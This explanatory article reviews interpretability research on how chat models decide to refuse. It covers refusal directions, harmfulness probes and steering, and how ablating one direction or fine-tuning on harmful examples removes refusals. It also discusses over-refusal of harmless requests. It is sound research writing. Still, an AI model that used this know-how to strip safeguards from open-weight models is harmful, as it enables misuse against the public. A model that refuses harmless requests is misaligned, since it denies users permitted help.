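# Whether Conditional Refusal Requires a Findable Internal Representation of Harmfulness

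## What is conditional refusal, and how is its trigger looked for inside a model?

In conditional refusal, a chat model declines some requests because of what they ask for and answers the rest. For example, a typical assistant will give instructions for making a pie, but will apologise and decline if asked how to make a bomb. The assistant is built on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network on a huge body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model behaves roughly as intended, so the distinction between harmful and harmless requests ends up somewhere in those weights rather than in a rule that someone wrote.

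The trigger's location matters for open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can run, inspect and alter. One argument holds that a model that refuses selectively must compute a harmfulness signal, meaning internal activity that differs between requests the model treats as harmful and those it treats as harmless. On this view the signal is compact (confined to a few directions, layers or weights), so anyone with the weights could find and suppress it. The alternative is that the decision is distributed over many parts of the network, none of which controls it alone. The harmfulness signal is distinct from a refusal signal, which is activity that pushes the model towards declining for any reason. It is also distinct from the gate, the part of the computation that turns information about the request into a decision to refuse or answer.

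### Refusing and not knowing

Some safeguards have no trigger, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed documents on dual-use biology from the training text and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. These models do badly on dangerous questions however the user phrases them, because they never learned the answers. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on biothreat-related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

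This kind of ignorance differs from having knowledge but no longer showing it. "Unlearning" methods try to delete knowledge after pretraining, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note that a little retraining can rapidly undo them, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there. They instead suppressed medical knowledge, their test case, during pretraining. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

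Filtering also has drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues' models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. And much dual-use knowledge has legitimate users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that filtering is hard to get right for such knowledge, where the developer cares more about what the model does for a given user than about what it has learned. The paper still judges filtering the safer option as long as robust safeguards after pretraining are lacking.

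A model trained for conditional refusal retains hazardous knowledge but shares it only under certain conditions. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) makes the condition unusually explicit by training a model to give hazardous answers when a special marker starts the assistant's turn, and to refuse without it. The operator's software can insert the marker there, but a user cannot. Because the developer chose the marker, they know one of the things the behaviour depends on. In an ordinary chat model, the condition is a learned distinction between kinds of request, and researchers have to look for it inside the model.

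### Where a request sits in the network

Chat models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. At every token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream. This vector initially represents the token, and each layer adds an update computed from the vector's current value. In Gemma-2-9B, a Google model used in several experiments on refusal, the vector has 3,584 coordinates. Components called attention heads carry information between positions, but only from earlier tokens to later ones.

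Because of this one-way flow, the vector at "make" in "Tell me how to make a pie" can't contain any information about the pie. The last token of the user's instruction is the first position where the network can have combined the whole request. It is followed by the template tokens, fixed markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These tokens are the same for every request, so if their activations differ between two prompts that differ only in the request, that difference must come from the request. The model also computes the first word of its reply at the last template token. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) therefore places the decision to refuse at the boundary between the template and the answer.

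Researchers usually look for a feature of the request as a direction, a unit vector in the space of activations. Their most common way of finding one is the difference in means. Write $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ for the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$ when the model runs on prompt $t$. Given a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $S$ of harmless ones, the difference in means is

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S}\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t).$$

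Dividing $\mathbf{r}$ by its length gives the direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, and the dot product $\mathbf{x}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ measures how far a new activation extends along it. Averaging cancels out what varies within each set, such as topic, and keeps whatever differs between the sets, so if the harmful prompts happen to be longer, the direction will partly track length.

### What the four methods can show

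The method that takes the least effort is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on recorded activations to predict some property of the prompt. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$, where $g$ turns a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant into a probability. If the probe labels new prompts correctly, the property is decodable, meaning that a simple formula can extract it from the activations. Correct labels on the training prompts are not enough to show this. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, fitted linear classifiers to ten prompts per category in Gemma's 3,584 dimensions, and warn that with so few points in so large a space any linear classifier separates the categories perfectly. They relied on evidence from interventions instead. Even a well-tested probe shows only a correlation,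 because it does not change the model's computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such techniques, describes probes as a common way to shortlist the layers and components worth intervening on.

Steering is an intervention in which a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observes the output. In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso's report of first experiments on Meta's Llama-2-7b-chat, steering made the model decline to explain how to make a smoothie. This shows that later layers respond to the direction and that activity along it can produce refusal. The experiment needs a control, because adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction may disrupt a network. Khindkar and Povarova forced on a set of internal features associated with harmful requests and got refusals on 8 of 50 harmless questions, including a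 reply that called learning Spanish potentially dangerous. Forcing on random features at matched strength produced no refusals in 150 trials.

In ablation, the researcher removes part of the model (a direction, a component or a set of weights) and checks whether the behaviour survives. If refusals stop while the model otherwise writes as before, they depended on the missing part. If refusals continue, that part may still contribute to them, since the network may have a second route to the same output. Arditi and Obeso, for example, found six attention heads whose outputs made the model refuse harmless requests when copied over from a harmful request and doubled in strength. When they ablated the same six heads on harmful requests, the model still refused, so the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary.

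Copying activations between runs in this way is called interchange patching, and the same report gives a small example. Arditi and Obeso wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", which differed only in the object. They ran the model on a harmful request, stored its activations, and then ran it on a harmless request, replacing one activation with the stored one. They measured how strongly the model favoured "Sorry" over "Sure" as its first word. Two of the effects were predictable. Patching the object's position early in the network replaces the harmless object with the harmful one, such as a pie with a bomb, and patching the last position late in the network overwrites the output. They also found an unexpected strong effect in layers 5 to 15 at the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn. When they patched that position at layer 9, the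 model refused, but its refusal was still about making a pie, which it grouped with harmful and illegal items.

So that position carried something, separate from the object's identity, that leads later layers to produce a refusal. Patching suits this question because it inserts values from a real run, whereas steering may create activations that the network never produces on its own. But a bomb and a pie differ in more than harmfulness, so this pair of prompts can't show that harmfulness itself triggered the refusal.

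First-word scores are a convenient measure of refusal, but they can miss cases where a model starts to refuse and then complies. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, examined a coding model after further training on harmful examples. On 32 of 110 harmful test requests, the model assigned a probability above 0.9 to opening with a refusal, but it went on to write harmful content on 22 of those 32.

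### Decodable is not the same as used

A property can be decoded from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* with small language networks. They trained some of the networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained probes to read the tense of new sentences from the networks' internal vectors. The probes were right 78 to 83% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and did about as well as probes on networks whose training pairs had mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with, because probe accuracy fell to 60 to 63% when the starting vectors were random.

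A chat model starts from far more than word vectors because it was pretrained on text full of crimes, warnings and disapproval. A probe that detects harmful requests may therefore be picking up something the model would represent even if it never refused anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, says more generally that activations can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access.

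Tian and colleagues found a gap of this sort in refusal itself. After further training on harmful examples, three models complied with 97 to 98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. Yet probes on their late layers could still tell harmful from harmless requests with an AUC above 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers trained new probes for each version of each model, so the original harmfulness signal may have changed in form. But the information was still there and no longer led to refusal, so a good harmfulness probe is weak evidence about the gate.

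Even when a probe tracks something causal, it doesn't reveal which parts of it matter. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B into features using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They ranked the features once by their weight in the probe and once by how sensitive the model's True-or-False answer was to them. The top of the two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the answers, against 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

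### The single-direction result

The modern study of refusal inside models starts with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which covers 13 open chat models of between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, at each template token and layer, and kept one of the resulting directions. Removing that direction from the model's activations made it stop refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

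This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give. On the prompts tested, ablation showed that a single direction, in a space of thousands of dimensions, was necessary for refusal, and steering showed that it was sufficient to cause it. The pattern held across models from different developers and of very different sizes.

It is unclear what that one dimension represents. The direction came from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, and a model that has learned to refuse processes the two sets differently in at least two ways. It represents the harmful prompts as harmful, and it prepares to refuse them. Suppose, as a toy case, that one coordinate of the residual stream equals 1 when the request is harmful and a second equals 1 when the model is about to refuse. Every harmful prompt then gives $(1,1)$ and every harmless prompt gives $(0,0)$. The difference in means is $(1,1)$,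 which points equally along both coordinates, and more prompts of the same kind will not change it. The interventions cannot separate the two coordinates either, because adding this vector switches both on and removing it switches both off.

The experiment alone therefore could not distinguish a harmfulness signal from a refusal signal. Despite their paper's title, Arditi and colleagues wrote that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". Separating the two signals requires requests where only one should be present, such as a harmless request that the model refuses anyway. Later work has complicated the result. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two signals, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad and colleagues, 2026) reports different directions for eleven kinds of refusal.

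## Why might refusal need a compact harmfulness signal?

Arditi and colleagues found the single direction in 13 particular models. Concluding that every selectively refusing model must contain something like it requires an argument that starts from behaviour alone. Researchers have sketched the mechanism behind such an argument. Arditi and Obeso guessed that Llama-2-7b-chat computes a harmfulness feature in its early and middle layers, and that later layers read this feature alongside the task and write a refusal if the feature is active. A commenter on their post replied that they would expect a small aligned model to work exactly this way. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a later post about Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, divides the process into three stages. Early layers compute whether to refuse, middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and later layers read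 it and produce the apology.

Neither post claims that refusal has to work this way. The argument that it does is a reconstruction, and it needs five separate claims:

1. The model carries information that separates the requests it refuses from those it answers.
2. That information is compact.
3. It represents harmfulness, and not just something that tends to accompany harmfulness.
4. Someone with the weights and some example prompts can find it.
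5. They can suppress it without ruining the model.

The first claim is close to a logical truth. The other four do not follow from it, so each needs evidence of its own.

### Different outputs require different activations

A network's weights are the same for every request. If two requests led to identical activations at every position after some layer, the later layers would do the same calculations for both and produce the same probability distribution over replies. So if a model reliably refuses one request and answers another, their activations must differ at every layer.

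Information theory has a general version of this point, the data processing inequality. Write $Z$ for whether a request is harmful, $H$ for all the activations after some layer, and $Y$ for the reply. Then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(H;Z),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The reply can't reveal more about harmfulness than the activations that produced it. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from networks, uses the inequality to argue that a model can use a concept only if its hidden states carry information about it.

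The inequality guarantees very little, because it also holds at the input, where the "information" is just the words of the request. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all settings of a transformer's weights, different prompts give different vectors at the last token. A request about pies therefore gets a different vector from a request about cakes, just as it does from a request about bombs. Harmful and harmless requests would have different activations even in a model that never refused anything.

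### The opening words as a narrow point

There is one place where the information does have to become compact. To choose the first word of its reply, the model takes its final residual vector $\mathbf{h}$ and computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, essentially the dot product of $\mathbf{h}$ with a vector $\mathbf{w}$ belonging to that token. Leaving aside a constant, its preference for "Sorry" over "Sure" is

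$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{Sorry}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{Sure}})\cdot\mathbf{h}.$$

If this number is positive for every request the model refuses and negative for every request it answers, then a single direction perfectly separates refused requests from answered ones. But that direction signals refusal and carries no information about the reason for it. Removing it just before the output would only remove the model's preference for one opening word, and the model could still decline in other words.

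Refusals tend to sound alike. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten fixed phrases, such as "I apologize" or "I cannot". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens. The paper attributes this to the training data, since people who write example replies almost never write one that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning has few harmful openings left to penalise.

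A narrow point at the output could also produce a compact signal further back, as Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, explains. When training pushes a model to begin its reply with token $r$, the push on the final vector is proportional to

$$\mathbf{w}_r - \sum_k p_k\mathbf{w}_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model currently gives to token $k$. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", the term $\mathbf{w}_r$ is the same each time, so the pushes tend to line up. Labunets measures how far a set of vectors spreads out by its stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share its total size. For the target first tokens, the stable rank is $1/\max_k f_k$, where $f_k$ is the share of refusals that start with token $k$. It equals 1 if all refusals start the same way and 16 if they use 16 openings equally often.

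In a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, Labunets took the activations on 60 harmful prompts, subtracted the average for harmless prompts, and found a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related concentration during training. In three models, the subspace it identified with refusal captured 82 to 89% of the energy (squared size) of the gradient from harmful examples. So there is good reason to expect a compact signal in models trained this way, but that reason depends on the training data, and other data might give a less compact signal.

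### What the first claim leaves open

A model could refuse selectively without having a compact harmfulness signal before the output. Suppose it has memorised a million forbidden requests and has a separate detector for each, all of which make "Sorry" a more likely first word. The model has the information needed to tell forbidden requests from others, but its refusals share only this effect on the first word.

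The information also doesn't have to represent harmfulness. A model that refused any request containing "kill" or "bomb" would seem to refuse selectively on many tests. XSTest, a set of harmless questions worded like unsafe ones, was designed partly to detect this behaviour.

The signal could represent the opposite of harmfulness. An analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a similar arrangement for questions the model can't answer. Features for "can't answer" are on by default, and features for familiar names switch them off. If the model handled harmful requests in the same way, the key signal would indicate that a request is safe, and suppressing it would make the model refuse more. Gemma shows hints of such an influence. On a prompt about hugging someone, *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* identified features for social gestures and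 farewells that pushed the model away from refusal.

Suppressing a real harmfulness signal could also impair other abilities, because a model needs information about harm for more than refusing. When a user asks Haiku for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, it declines because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. It needs the same knowledge to tell someone which cleaning products never to mix. Removing the signal might therefore make the model's safety advice worse if the rest of the network uses the same copy of that information, but it might do little damage if the refusal mechanism has its own copy.

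### A signal that averages cannot find

The claim that the signal is findable fails for a hypothetical model that stores two facts about a request as signs. The first coordinate is $+1$ if the user wants to switch a device on and $-1$ if they want to switch it off. The second is $+1$ if the device is dangerous, such as a bomb, and $-1$ if it is protective, such as a carbon monoxide alarm. A request is harmful when the product of the two signs is $+1$, as in switching on the bomb, $(1,1)$, or switching off the alarm, $(-1,-1)$. It is harmless when the product is $-1$, as in switching on the alarm, $(1,-1)$, or switching off the bomb, $(-1,1)$.

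If the four requests are equally common, the harmful ones average to $(0,0)$, and so do the harmless ones. The difference in means is therefore zero, which leaves no direction to ablate or steer with. A linear probe can't classify all four correctly either, because $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b$ would have to be positive for both harmful requests and negative for both harmless ones. Adding the two harmful values cancels the $\mathbf{w}$ terms and leaves $2b>0$, but adding the two harmless values leaves $2b<0$. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four correctly, for instance by flagging only the request to switch on the bomb.

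*LEACE* proves more generally that if every class has the same mean, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. Convex losses are a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy, the usual choice for training probes. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average point. When all the classes share that point, this lower bound equals the loss of a constant guess. In this example, the best probe under cross-entropy gives every request a 50% chance of being harmful. A probe can still label three out of four requests correctly, because the number of correct labels isn't a convex loss.

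But the model has to act on the condition, and to do that it must compute the product. Two neurons are enough:

$$n_1 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\,-x_1-x_2).$$

The harmful requests now give $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and both harmless ones give $(0,0)$. The means are $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, so they now differ, and a probe that checks whether $n_1+n_2$ exceeds 1 classifies all four requests correctly. A researcher who tried every layer would find the signal as soon as the network had computed it, even though the earlier layer alone would reveal nothing. Cryptography offers candidates for a stronger form of hiding that might survive a search of every layer.

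Linear probes may be able to read such combinations in ordinary language models even before the models use them. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post, reports that linear probes on Llama-2-13B could read the "exclusive or" of two features even when the model had no obvious use for it. The exclusive or is true when exactly one of the features is present, and is equivalent to a product of signs. One example combined whether a statement began with "Alice" and whether it contained "not". A commenter who tried something similar on another model got over 90% on each feature but at most 75% on the combination, which a probe can reach without finding the combination at all. So a linear probe will sometimes find this kind of condition before the model uses it, but not reliably.

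### Refusal works on new requests

Refusal generalises, and this is the best further support for a compact signal. Chat models refuse harmful requests that did not appear in their training, and they can learn to do so from few examples. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) used a training set of 2,000 examples, only 200 of them harmful requests, and cited earlier evidence that a small amount of safety data can make a model much less harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used 256 safety examples in its main experiments. No list of 256 entries could cover the ways people might ask for help with a crime, so the network must have some internal basis for treating new requests as similar to ones in its training.

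Much of what lets a model tell unsafe requests from safe ones probably comes from pretraining. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained models on responses alone, without the requests. They mixed 100 to 500 refusals that explained a safety policy into 1,000 ordinary responses and tested the models on unsafe requests. These models' ability to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones can't have come from example requests in this training, because there were none.

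The analysis of Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, that were active mostly on text like that used in pretraining. These fed more general "harmful request" features, which were active in conversations. When the researchers extracted features using pretraining data alone, they found very few related to refusal. They hypothesize that a model learns many separate kinds of harm during pretraining and that later training links these together. A shared feature would then be efficient, since connecting it to refusal once would cover every kind of harm that feeds it.

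Transfer between languages also supports a shared code. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which a probe could identify a prompt's language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1 but only 40% at layer 11 (chance is 17%). The middle layers had lost much of the difference between languages, and the harm signal there was common to all of them. The model still refused unequally across languages, so a shared harm signal does not ensure that the gate responds to it equally.

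These results rule out a lookup table, but many other mechanisms are possible between a lookup table and a single feature. For example, Nikankin and colleagues, whose work the Transformer Circuits Thread summarises, proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a pattern in the input and promote answers that fit it. Together, the neurons get the answer right without a general algorithm. Similarly, a few hundred overlapping harm detectors could cover new requests.

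The mistakes models make also suggest that they learn something slightly different from harmfulness. *Refuse without Refusal* compared models trained on bare refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, or on both. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests than the others, and this held as the safety data grew from 256 to 2,048 examples. If training had simply connected an accurate harmfulness detector to refusal, the form of the replies should have mattered much less.

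### Four designs with similar behaviour

At least four internal designs could produce refusals that generalise. The simplest has one shared harm feature. The network may detect bombs, scams and poisons in different ways, but each detection produces the same signal, which is the gate's only input. All five claims could hold for such a model, provided little else depends on the feature.

Alternatively, many category detectors could feed one gate without any general representation of harm. The commenter on Arditi and Obeso's post expected something like this, with the model summing features for different kinds of objectionable content. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives examples from Gemma. When the researchers strengthened an infectious-disease feature while the model processed a question about testing a new bacterium, it refused, citing a "potentially dangerous pathogen".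 Features for sexual content and scams had similar effects on other prompts. The researchers wrote the three prompts to be close to the border of refusal and describe them as very cherry-picked. The gate's output could still be compact in this design, but it would represent refusal rather than harmfulness.

There is also evidence that models represent different kinds of danger differently. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) compared the directions for harmful content and for unsafe use of software tools in two models. The directions were nearly perpendicular through most layers, and each was worse at ranking examples of the other risk. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* tested more directly whether models use separate category detectors or a shared feature. It added the category-specific part of a harm signal at one layer and measured whether later activations moved towards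 the general harm direction. If they do, the categories feed a common signal. If the model refuses without such a shift, the detectors may trigger refusal separately.

In a model with redundant gates, several parts of the network could each trigger a refusal alone. Arditi and Obeso found six attention heads that were sufficient but not necessary for refusal, which suggests this kind of redundancy. They took the result as a sign of other pathways.

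The last design builds the condition into the computation of the answer, with no separate decision to decline. The network computes its answer differently when the request is harmful, and in the extreme case it can't produce a good answer unless the condition for answering holds.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions that it normally answered perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the user first stated a harmful intention. In 93% of cases, an internal feature for "correct answer" was still more active on the right option. But harm features and a refusal feature together lowered the attention to that option from the heads that usually carry it forward, so this step in selecting the answer was no longer reliable.

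However, the fusion was far from complete. Turning down that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Turning down a harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not work consistently, and Goel and colleagues suggest that harm detection may be more distributed than the refusal feature. If so, this behaviour would combine a compact refusal signal with a less compact harmfulness signal, which is not what the five claims require.

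The four designs predict different results from two experiments:

| Design | Train a harm probe on some categories and test it on others | Remove one component |
|---|---|---|
| Shared harm feature | Works well | Removing the feature stops refusals of every kind of harm |
| Category detectors, one gate | Works poorly where categories have little in common | Removing a detector affects one category; removing the gate affects all |
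| Redundant gates | Works well if the gates read similar information | Little change until several gates are gone |
| Condition fused with the answer | May work, since the network still has to detect harm | Refusals weaken only as the answers get worse |

The probe results alone can't show whether refusal depends on a general harm feature, because a model that refuses using category detectors could also contain such a feature without using it for refusal.

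### Why removing one gate may show nothing

Suppose a model has five redundant gates, each of which catches 60% of harmful requests, and suppose their misses are independent. A harmful request gets through only if all five miss it, so together they catch

$$1 - 0.4^5 \approx 99\%.$$

Removing any one gate lowers this to 97.4%, and removing two lowers it to 93.6%. Someone who ablated the gates one at a time would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that none of them is involved in refusal.

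False alarms also accumulate across gates. If each of the five gates wrongly fires on 1% of harmless requests, again independently, the model refuses $1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$ of them. Keeping the total at 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.2% per gate. Training that penalises needless refusals therefore somewhat favours fewer or more accurate gates.

The gates' errors are probably not independent, because gates trained on the same examples would tend to miss some of the same requests. In the worst case, all five miss the same 40%, and the model catches no more than a single gate would. Their false alarms would also overlap, so the false alarm rate could fall back to 1%.

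A direction found by averaging can affect several gates at once. Suppose a model has five gates, each with its own coordinate that equals 1 when the gate fires and 0 otherwise, and the model refuses if any coordinate exceeds 0.5. Each gate averages 0.6 on harmful requests and 0.01 on harmless ones, so the difference in means points equally along all five coordinates. If $k$ gates fire on a request, removing this direction lowers every coordinate by $k/5$. The coordinates of the firing gates remain at 0.8 or 0.6 when one or two gates fire, which is enough to cause a refusal, but fall to 0.4 or below when three or more fire. The model would go from refusing 99% of harmful requests to refusing about 31%. Removing a single direction can therefore greatly reduce refusal even when no single gate controls it, though a partial reduction like this one would suggest that more than one gate is involved.

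If all five gates instead write to the same direction, removing that direction disables them all. Real models seem to differ in this respect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that refusal depends on a narrow band of layers, as it would with a single localised gate. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B whose removal stopped refusals and left the text coherent.

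## Are harmfulness and refusal encoded as the same signal?

Arditi and colleagues' single direction could have been a harmfulness signal, a refusal signal or a mixture, because harmfulness and refusal occur together when a model works as intended. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by looking at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. In the toy case with one coordinate for harm and one for refusal, these mistakes have the values $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which correctly handled requests never have.

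The study used chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers sorted requests into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. All requests in this first test were plainly worded, with no role-play or other attempt to get around refusal.

### Requests that the model gets wrong

Zhao and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token. Both positions can hold information about the whole request, but the models' refusals depended heavily on the presence of the template tokens. This suggested that some processing that affects refusal happens between the two positions.

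At each position and layer, the researchers found the average activation for refused harmful requests, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{RH}$, and for accepted harmless ones, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{AH}$. They then measured which average a mistaken case was closer to. One version of their score is

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \cos(\mathbf{x},\boldsymbol{\mu}_{RH}) - \cos(\mathbf{x},\boldsymbol{\mu}_{AH}),$$

which is positive when the activation $\mathbf{x}$ is closer to the refused harmful requests. If activations group by harmfulness, harmful requests that the model answered should score high and harmless requests that it refused should score low. If they group by what the model does, the pattern should be the other way round.

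The mistakes clustered with requests of the same harmfulness at the last instruction token, regardless of how the model responded, but with requests that got the same response at the last template token. The last instruction token was the only position tested near the end of the prompt where both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in all three models.

Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in this evidence. A model might refuse a harmless request because, by the last template token, it has come to represent the request as harmful. An intervention is needed to rule this out, because the activations at that token would still group by harmfulness as the model mistakenly judged it.

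### The reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues took the difference in means between harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token as a harmfulness direction, and found a refusal direction at the last template token. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees. But steering the models along either direction made them refuse harmless requests. This would happen if the first direction represents harmfulness and the second represents refusal, but it would also happen if both represent refusal.

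To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to different words. They restated the request as something the user wants to do and asked, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. "Certainly" is a typical way to start complying with a request, and "No" resembles a refusal. A harmful request, which should ordinarily lead to refusal words, should therefore lead to "Certainly" in this task.

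The two directions should therefore push the answer in opposite ways. If the harmfulness direction changes what the model represents about the request, adding it should turn "No" into "Certainly". If the refusal direction just makes refusal words more likely, adding it should favour "No" even when the request is harmful. The answers came out as follows:

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
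|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (direction added) | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (direction subtracted) | "No" |

These results held in general, but not for every request. For the cake request, the harmfulness direction reversed the answer, while the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result is weak evidence by itself, because an intervention with no effect would also leave the answer at "No". The bomb request is more informative because adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", meaning that the request could not cause harm. If the refusal direction encoded harmfulness, it should have reinforced "Certainly".

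The harmfulness direction can't just promote certain words either, because it produced refusals on ordinary requests but a word that usually opens a compliant reply in the inversion task. The simplest explanation is that later layers treat the direction as information about the request and use it for whatever task the prompt sets. These results show that the model can use the signal to answer a question about harm, but not that the gate uses the same signal when the model refuses an ordinary request.

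### Is answering "No" a refusal?

A commenter on the paper's forum post asked what "refusal rate" meant in the inversion results. In the earlier steering experiment it was the share of replies containing phrases such as "Sorry", but in the inversion task it seemed to be the share of "No" answers. Because answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it, the commenter argued that the refusal direction had failed to produce a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

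The authors confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They said the direction's name mainly describes its function, since adding it makes the model produce words that mean refusal, with the exact words depending on context. They hypothesised that fine-tuning teaches a model to use such words for certain prompts, so the direction may work at a shallower level than a decision to decline. When the commenter asked what would happen without the forced choice, the authors expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No".

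The main result still holds despite this objection, because it depends on the harmfulness direction producing "Certainly" where the refusal direction does not. But the objection makes the refusal direction harder to interpret. The direction may promote negative replies in general, which are refusals when the prompt is a request for help. That would fit Labunets's account of how similar opening words produce a compact signal.

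### Harm differs by category more than refusal does

Zhao and colleagues also found separate harmfulness directions for different categories of risk, and these varied more across categories than the refusal directions did. We would expect roughly this pattern if many category detectors feed one refusal gate. Someone looking for a single harmfulness direction would then find an average of several.

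The paper suggests that this might help explain why fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe requests in one area can make it behave unsafely in others. If the fine-tuning mostly changes a refusal signal that all the categories share, the change would spread even though the categories' harm signals are separate. The paper does not test this explanation.

Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests reversed its behaviour but left its internal harmfulness signal "largely unchanged". Tian and colleagues found similar evidence with retrained probes, but could not show that the original signal had survived.

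*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) checks this in 12 small models from four families, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family includes a base model (pretraining only), a chat model, and an altered chat model whose weights no longer write to the refusal direction. In the altered model, a harmfulness direction taken from the chat model worked almost as well as one found there directly, with an AUC at most 0.003 lower. So the old signal was still readable after the model had lost its refusal direction. But editing out one direction changes a model less than fine-tuning does, so this only partly answers the question about Tian and colleagues' models.

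The same signal also seems to exist before a model learns to refuse. In three of the four families, Llorente-Saguer could use the base model's harmfulness direction in the chat model with a loss of at most 0.01. The exception was Gemma-3, whose direction turned by 73 degrees between the two versions. At a 1% false alarm rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model. The chat model still encoded harmfulness in its own direction, which caught 75.1%. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) also found harmfulness decodable in base models, while the chat versions wrote a stronger and more selective refusal signal. These results fit the hypothesis, from the analysis of Haiku, that later training builds on kinds of harm learned in pretraining.

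### How separate are the two directions?

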